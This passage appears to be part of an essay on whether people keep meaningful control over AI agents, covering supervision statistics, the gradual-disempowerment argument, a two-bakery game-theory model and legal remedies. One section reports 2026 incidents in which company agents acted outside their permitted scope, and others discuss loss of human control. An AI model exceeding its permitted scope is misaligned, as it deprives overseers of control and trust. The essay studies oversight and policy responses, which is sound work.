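Usage records provide some evidence of how closely people supervise language-model agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. That figure is consistent with the reflexive approval that critics expect, but does not prove it. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, the 70 that users refused could include all ten or none of them. To learn whether users catch harmful requests, researchers would have to insert requests that they know to be bad and measure how often users refuse them.

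Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from checking each step in advance to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

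This pattern supports the defenders more than a steady decline in attention would have. People who no longer approve each step can still have aims that the agent must follow, and can still correct it. But interruptions partly replace refusals, because someone who checks every step can object before the agent acts and has less need to interrupt it later. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it needs more correction. The data also don't measure how often people should have stepped in.

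Programming is also unusually easy to supervise. A programmer can run the code, see whether it works and return to an earlier version if it does not. But a bakery owner cannot undo an email sent to a supplier or a Saturday that a baker has already missed. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in showing that people supervise it well, although the high approval rate does not clearly suggest that they do. These records cover one kind of work, and there seem to be none as good for agents that run shops or rosters.

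### Whether people can still stop them

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their agents had acted outside their permitted scope, and both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause. Anthropic said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier forms of training for several weeks.

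Critics can fairly cite the incidents as failures of tracking, since the agents did things that the people in charge had reasons to forbid. The pauses count against the stronger claim that agents have already escaped human control, because the work stopped when people decided to stop it. But most of this evidence is about training and testing inside the companies that built the models. It is less clear what would happen if thousands of businesses depended on an agent every day and someone had to switch it off.

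Being able to stop a system is also only part of meaningful human control. A person who can halt a system but cannot make it respond to her reasons can only accept everything it does or do without it. The bakery's owner would be in this position if she could unplug the agent but never get it to keep the price of rye steady. A wrong attack by a weapon cannot be undone, so a stop that comes after the first mistake may help very little. The experts' draft in Geneva therefore combined deactivation with limits on area, time and targets that apply from the start.

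### Mastery as an aim

All these arguments assume that control is worth having. Heidegger saw the wish to master technology as part of enframing, and a follower of his would find plenty of evidence for that in this literature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to express moral considerations as requirements for engineers, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to mark out the morally significant situations in advance. The follower would say that this turns concern for a colleague into another specification to meet, and that an owner who made her agent track her reasons perfectly would be treating even her own kindness as something to manage.

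Defenders can answer that control in their sense differs from mastery. The agoraphobic who cannot go out to help lacks control because he cannot respond to something that matters, and more power over the street would not change that. A system under meaningful control must likewise respond to reasons, including some that may count against what its owner wants. If a baker's need for sleep is among the relevant reasons, an agent that tracks it will not assign him a late shift followed by an early one, however much money this would save.

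This answer depends on which reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's unlawful commander has her weapon under control because it serves her purposes, and that is what Heidegger meant by mastery. To distinguish control from mastery, defenders would have to require systems to respond to the reasons of the people they affect as well as those of the people who deploy them. That standard would be more demanding and more contested, because someone would have to decide between the baker's sleep and the customers' wish for fresh bread at six.

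Heidegger's objection also gives little help to people who already live with such systems. If governments stopped trying to control autonomous weapons, the weapons would still exist, and the people they threaten would lose a protection. But the objection does identify an option that discussions of control can easily miss. The owner can spend months making the agent's rosters respond to her reasons, or she can decide that she does not want to optimise arranging shifts over coffee, and let the agent handle only the flour.

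## Whether competition makes the loss of control unavoidable

A bakery owner can refuse to let an agent schedule her staff, but a rival who uses one may put her out of business. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition across whole societies could push people out of economic, political and cultural life until they have little influence left, even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants.

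### Why institutions have needed people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Firms therefore need people as customers and workers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. Customs and beliefs depend on people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. If software takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to treat people well.

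Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees it. This is partly empirical, but it also depends on what counts as good enough.
2. People keep institutions that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. This is an empirical claim about history.
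3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. This is an empirical prediction.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. This is also an empirical prediction.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to others, as when the tobacco industry used its profits to influence laws and public opinion. How strongly this happens is an empirical question.
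6. If the changes go far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which would be a catastrophe. The first half is empirical, and the second is a value judgement that few would dispute.

Two further empirical assumptions make the loss of control look unavoidable: AI must become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and organisations that keep people in charge must lose out to those that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues do not say that the outcome is certain, and they think people can still prevent it.

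Their evidence for the third step includes "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens than states that live on taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may outlast the needs that helped to create them. Pensioners also keep considerable political influence after they stop working, because they vote. Neither case is conclusive, because Norway still depends on its people's work and no country has yet managed without it.

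Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for an outcome in which people may grow richer through shares or state payments while making fewer and fewer decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that ends with human consumption at zero. Machines in the model can make either consumer goods or more machines, and some of them multiply too fast. Because people in the market cannot perfectly distinguish these from ordinary machines, they spread until machines produce only more machines. Absolute disempowerment is therefore possible in theory without anyone seizing power, but only if people cannot reliably identify the machines that multiply too fast.

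### Marx on competition

Marx makes a related claim in the chapter of *Capital* on the working day. He says the treatment of workers does not depend on any one employer's good or ill will, because competition imposes the laws of capitalism on each employer as "external coercive laws". A kind manufacturer who shortened the day would have higher costs than his rivals. Marx cites an 1863 petition in which 26 pottery firms, including Wedgwood's, deplored the overwork of children, said they could not stop it by agreement among themselves, and asked for a law. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the following year.

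Even when competition constrains every firm in an industry, a legislature can still change the rules under which they compete. Firms may also exaggerate what a rule would cost them. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that cotton mills earned their entire net profit in the last hour of the working day. Parliament limited the working day for women and young people to ten hours in 1847, and the mills remained profitable.

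Marx's factory owners, however, needed workers, and competition drove them to gather workers in large numbers, which Marx thought would help the workers to organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition has the opposite effect, because it favours firms that need fewer people. Workers campaigned for the Factory Acts for decades, and they could strike. If agents did their jobs, a strike would cost the owner nothing. The remedy of 1864 may therefore be available only while owners still depend on people's work.

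### Two bakeries

This invented example shows how competition could produce a result nobody wants. Two bakeries each earn $1,000 a week, and each owner decides whether a person must approve her agent's decisions. Approval costs $100 a week in wages and delays. Each owner values knowing and controlling what happens in her shop at $160 a week, so approval leaves her $60 better off if her rival requires it too. If only one bakery drops approval, it takes $150 of weekly profit from the other because its agent reacts faster. The table shows what each combination is worth to the owners per week.

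| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A $1,060, B $1,060 | A $910, B $1,150 |
| A drops approval | A $1,150, B $910 | A $1,000, B $1,000 |

A gains $90 by dropping approval whether B keeps it or drops it. If B drops it, for example, A gets $1,000 instead of $910 by dropping it too. B faces the same choice, so both drop approval, and each ends up $60 worse off than if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here even though the agents obey their owners throughout.

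The result depends on how much an owner gains from speed. If a faster agent took less than $60 from the other bakery, both owners would keep approval.

The value of approval may also fall. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people may become less attentive when an agent keeps asking for approval, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Suppose an owner understands the orders so poorly that control is worth only $90 to her. Approval then costs more than it is worth, so she willingly drops it. She no longer faces a dilemma and would say in a survey that she is content, but only because she had little control left to lose.

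### What a law could change

Suppose an unsupervised agent does $120 of damage a week to customers and suppliers, approval would prevent that damage, and a new law makes the owner pay for it. If her rival keeps approval, an owner now gets $1,030 by dropping it and $1,060 by keeping it. If her rival drops it, she gets $880 by dropping it and $910 by keeping it. Both owners therefore keep approval, even if neither trusts the other. The law works because the damages exceed the $90 that each owner would gain by dropping approval without the law. If the damages were only $50, both would still drop it.

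The law would still not help a baker if the agent refused their request for a Saturday off. An insurer could also undo the law's effect by charging every bakery the same premium, whether or not a person approves the agent's decisions.

The owners could instead agree on a standard that requires approval. Each would still gain $90 a week by secretly breaking it, so someone would have to check. If an inspector catches a cheat one week in three, the fine must be more than $270 to deter cheating. Two neighbours might manage without fines, since each can watch the other and retaliate, but a thousand firms could hardly do so. A competition authority might also object if rivals agreed to slow down their pricing. A legislature is better placed to set the standard, but it would have to define approval, or owners would hire someone to approve everything without reviewing it.

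Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI's autonomy and ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more to gain from evading a rule when it costs them more. Redistribution is also dangerous because people who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

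Evasion is less of a problem in the bakery example because the law leaves both owners better off, so they have a reason to support it, as the pottery firms did. The objection is stronger when a rule protects employees or the public at the owners' expense.

### Agents for people without a voice

Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would represent people and keep up with faster systems. A baker's agent could check his roster against the law on working hours and draft a complaint. British Uber drivers needed a campaigning organisation and university researchers to work out what had happened to their pay, and an agent might do much of that work for a single driver.

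Staff may also tell software things they would not tell a manager. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) describe a retailer that gave shop employees an app for questions about products and stock. Employees also asked it personal questions that revealed insecurities about their jobs or tensions in their teams. Managers received feedback through the app that they might never have heard otherwise, though the employees may not have meant it for them.

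Some people would have better agents than others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people with weaker agents got worse prices and hardly noticed. Hadfield and Koh see another danger in agents that bargain too hard. People often gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are, and in principle they can make an agent as stubborn as they like. Suppose a contract between a bakery and a mill would create $40 of benefit to divide. If each owner tells their agent to accept no less than $30, there is no deal, although both owners would have been happy with $20.

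Even an agent that represents its owner perfectly does not give him bargaining power. If a bakery no longer needs bakers, a baker has no labor to withhold, however well his agent argues. The agent would help him more in court or before an election, where his rights do not depend on his being useful to anyone.

### Registering agents

Courts can't make an owner pay if nobody knows whose agent did the damage. Hadfield and Koh ask how the law should redraw the boundary of the firm and what legal infrastructure would encourage agents to behave well. A register would be a basic part of that infrastructure. Before an agent could make contracts, someone would have to register it under a number linked to a person or firm legally responsible for it. A miller could look up whose agent had placed an order, and an unpaid worker on RentAHuman could find out whom to sue. A regulator could suspend the registration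 of an agent that kept causing harm.

A register would not remove the $90 that an owner gains by dropping approval, but it would help victims collect the damages that outweigh that gain. It would be less useful for controlling the machines in Ely and Szentes's model unless someone also inspected them, because people can learn little about how a machine behaves from its owner's name.

Ruan (2026) goes further in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* and proposes making agents legally identifiable businesses. Separate parts of the system would set an agent's rules, carry out its tasks and judge the results. Careful agents tend to be slower and more expensive than careless ones, and Ruan hopes to remove this disadvantage by building the checks into a network that all agents use. This would create a shared standard for approval, with software doing much of the checking. But Ruan's case study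 is only a design exercise, and the scheme relies on a digital token from the foundation he works for, so his confidence in it needs independent support.

### Tools instead of agents

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to the economy in which firms develop AI. They argue that competition and the pursuit of profit and speed work against safety, and that developers in an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth too. They want to treat AI as a commons and to replace optimising with satisficing, which means stopping when a result is good enough. They also prefer tools that extend people's abilities over agents that act for them. Under these proposals, the bakery's owner might use a program that forecasts sales but leaves her to decide how much to bake, or she might tell an agent to bring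 waste below 5 per cent and then stop making changes.

With a tool, it is much easier to trace a decision to someone who understands it. But an owner who chooses a tool, like one who keeps approval, may lose $150 a week to a rival with an agent. Ending economic growth would not change this by itself. The bakeries' combined profit before the cost of approval is always $2,000, and both still drop approval because each can gain at the other's expense. Keeping tools in use therefore requires a rule that binds both owners, or a form of ownership that ends the rivalry. A single owner of both bakeries would keep approval, though she could also charge monopoly prices.

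### Competition between states

If a government requires human approval, its firms may lose business to firms abroad. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states face much the same pressure as companies, especially in defence, where a country that relies on people may be at a disadvantage. If cautious countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who warn in a study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". There is no world legislature to fine a country for dropping human approval, and the talks in Geneva have produced no treaty on autonomous weapons.

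This pressure varies widely between trades. A bakery in Lyon does not compete with one in Shanghai, so France can regulate bakers' rosters without China's agreement. The same is true of taxis, care homes and most shops. Authorities in a large market can also impose their rules on foreign firms that want to do business there, as the Dutch authorities did with Uber. Software, finance and weapons are much harder to regulate in one country, because a firm or army elsewhere can exploit the advantage of speed.

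Even in these fields, competitors do not always do what competition seems to require. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, yet both paused some of their work after the incidents of 2026. The pauses lasted only a few weeks, so they are weak evidence that firms would accept a lasting disadvantage.

### What firms have delegated so far

*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) says that comparable global data are not yet available on the tasks firms delegate to AI or on human override. Adoption figures are easier to find. Ruan cites a 2025 source that found 35 per cent of enterprises had adopted agents and another 44 per cent planned to. But a firm can count as an adopter whether its agent drafts emails or signs contracts.

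Between 2023 and 2025, Armstrong and Shah's group at MIT conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies, mostly large and established ones, in health care, retail, finance, insurance, property and manufacturing. Where companies used generative AI, employees moved from doing tasks to supervising them. For example, some customer service staff now oversee a customer's conversation with a bot instead of talking to the customer.

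Becoming a supervisor of automated systems can make a worker's job better or worse. Armstrong and Shah contrast nuclear plant operators, whose work is widely considered interesting and well paid, with factory workers who oversee automated machines, often for lower pay. They found that companies used AI in very different ways, with no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. They conclude that employers have considerable freedom to decide how AI affects jobs.

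This counts against the idea that competition already determines how firms use AI. However, many interviewees were managers, who may see more choice than their staff do. Most of the applications in the study draft text or answer questions, so they involve less delegation than an agent that runs a shop. Google also helped fund the study.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews and covers 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar, because firms that expect to automate a task have less reason to train people for it. But firms also hire less when business is slow, and Anthropic's customers may not be typical.

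Firms may not yet gain much by dropping oversight. Business Today's *As companies lean on AI, a Microsoft study flags a growing risk* (2026) describes a test in which 19 models repeatedly edited documents. Even the best lost about a quarter of the content over 20 rounds, and the errors were easy to miss. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports on a survey of 6,000 digital workers, which found that AI saved them about 11 hours a week but that they spent more than six checking and correcting its output. An AI company sponsors the institute behind the survey.

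The advantage of dropping oversight may grow as models improve. IBM's *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds* reports an MIT estimate that models can already do half to three-quarters of text-based job tasks to a minimally sufficient standard without human edits. On current trends, this could rise to 80 to 95 per cent for most such tasks by 2029. Reviewers would then find fewer mistakes, and employers would find it harder to justify paying them.

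### What would count as disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much it spends without supervision. In politics, they would track the complexity of laws and AI's role in making policy. Most of these figures would measure delegation, which is not the same as disempowerment, because an owner who lets an agent order the flour may be able to take the task back.

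A more informative test would be whether outcomes still change when people try to change them. Researchers could record how often managers override an agent, whether the correction lasts, and whether firms that make such corrections lose business. They could also ask firms to work without their agents for a week and see whether the staff still know how. In the survey of digital workers, 41 per cent said that they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain. This is worrying because people can hardly correct what they don't understand, but a single survey cannot show whether the problem is growing.

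For whole societies, the most important test is whether institutions that need people less also treat them worse. Suppose AI pushed labour's share of GDP far below 60 per cent in some countries. If governments there cut schools and restricted protest more than governments in similar countries where the share held up, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would have strong support. If people kept their services and their votes, as Norwegians did after the discovery of oil, the third step of the argument would look much weaker. EconoTimes notes that society-wide disempowerment is so far a scenario that nobody has measured. But waiting for conclusive evidence would be risky, because people who had already lost their influence could do little to act on it.
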